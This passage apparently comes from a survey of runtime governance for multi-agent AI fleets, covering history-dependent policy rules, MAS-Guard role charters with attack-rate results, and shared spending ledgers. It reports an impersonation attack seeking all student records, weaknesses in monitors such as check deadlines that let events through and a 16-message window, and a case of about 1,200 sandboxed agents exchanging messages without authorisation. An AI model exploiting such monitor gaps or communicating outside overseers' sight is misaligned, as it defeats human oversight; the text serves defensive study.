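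### Rules that depend on the whole organisation

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes a more general form for such rules. Its policy function takes four inputs: which agent is acting, what it has done so far, what it proposes to do next, and the current state of the organisation. From these it calculates the probability that the proposed action violates a policy. An ordinary permission list is a special case that ignores the agent's past.

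One example is a bank that must keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals away from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a deal and then asks a trading agent for help. Each agent may have permission for its own step, but together they can leak the information to the traders. A rule against this must depend on both agents' histories.

The shared state plays the same role as the ledger, and an operator can also use it to limit risk. Small risks accumulate over a fleet's many actions, and Kaptein and colleagues want to keep the expected number of violations acceptable across the whole fleet. An operator could therefore subtract each action's estimated probability of a violation from a shared risk budget. This would work only if the probabilities were accurate, and Kaptein and colleagues list risk calibration as an open problem.

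Kaptein and colleagues also object to human approval as a general solution. If 1,000 agents each ask for approval once an hour and each request takes three minutes to review, 50 people would have to review requests without a break. Rules about an agent's history can limit human review to the cases that need it. However, the proposal is conceptual and they present no experiments, so they haven't measured its runtime overhead or how many agents it can handle.

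### Role contracts that agents can share

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) lets several agents with the same role share one set of rules, called an "agent charter". The charter describes the role's purpose, which messages its agents may receive and send, and which abilities they may use. When an agent joins, the operator adds it to a register and assigns it a charter, so the register grows but the charter stays the same.

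The operator also specifies which agents may contact each other. Ten agents have 90 possible one-way connections and 1,000 have 999,000, so a large fleet needs a default for unlisted connections. MAS-Guard lets the operator set this default to block the connection, allow it, or return a warning to the agent.

Ordinary code checks connections, message formats and declared abilities. Language models check whether a message fits the sender's and receiver's roles. For agents whose software exposes their inner steps, additional models check user messages, tool results and tool calls. If the checks give different results, the strictest response applies.

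In one test, an agent had to prepare a quiz for one student, but an attacker posing as a director asked for every student's records. The agent's own checks and the code that checked the request's format both let the request through, but the model that compared it with the charter blocked it.

Across six collections of tests, MAS-Guard reduced successful attacks on agents using the language model GPT-5.6-Terra from 27.1 to 4.8 percent, while success on harmless tasks fell only from 50.0 to 48.4 percent. Kachuee and colleagues also switched the parts on separately:

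| Active checks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1% |
| Code only | 26.4% |
| Models that judge messages against charters | 21.7% |
| Models that check each agent's own steps | 7.8% |
| Both kinds of model | 5.1% |
| Everything | 4.8% |

Code alone made almost no difference, because many attacks used permitted connections and valid formats. Nearly all the protection therefore came from models that can make mistakes. A charter also differs from an assume-guarantee contract, because there is no proof that the whole team is safe if every agent obeys its own charter.

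MAS-Guard checks an agent's own steps using at most the latest 16 messages. This helps limit how much text each check has to process, but the model doing the check can't take earlier messages into account. The operator may also set a deadline for all checks on an event. If the deadline passes, MAS-Guard cancels the unfinished checks and lets the event through. In a busy fleet, slow checks could miss the deadline, and the guarantee would then fail. The tests included small teams, such as a coordinator with one agent for database queries and another for notifications, and they don't show how the system would perform with hundreds of agents.

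### Agents that are not really separate

Many of these difficulties would disappear if agents couldn't influence one another, since an operator could then check each one separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) documents a case at OpenAI where agents did influence one another. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes exchanged messages without authorisation, according to a post of the same title by the co-investigator Greenblatt (2026).

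Isolation gets harder to maintain as a fleet grows because it has to hold between every pair of agents, and 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs. Agents also often share infrastructure, so a single fault could connect many of them.

Some rules depend more than others on keeping agents isolated from one another. A filter that keeps separate labels for each agent can fail as soon as two agents exchange data without the filter detecting it. FORGE can follow information between agents, but only through channels that it records. The shared ledger keeps total spending below $4,000 even if all the agents plan their purchases together, because its guarantee doesn't depend on what information they have.

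But the ledger works only if every payment passes through it. Toyoda and colleagues point out that any runtime control can check only the actions that cross the point where it is installed. They measure a control's coverage by comparing its records with the operating system's. A company could likewise compare its ledger with its bank statement. If a payment on the statement is missing from the ledger, at least one agent can spend money without being checked.
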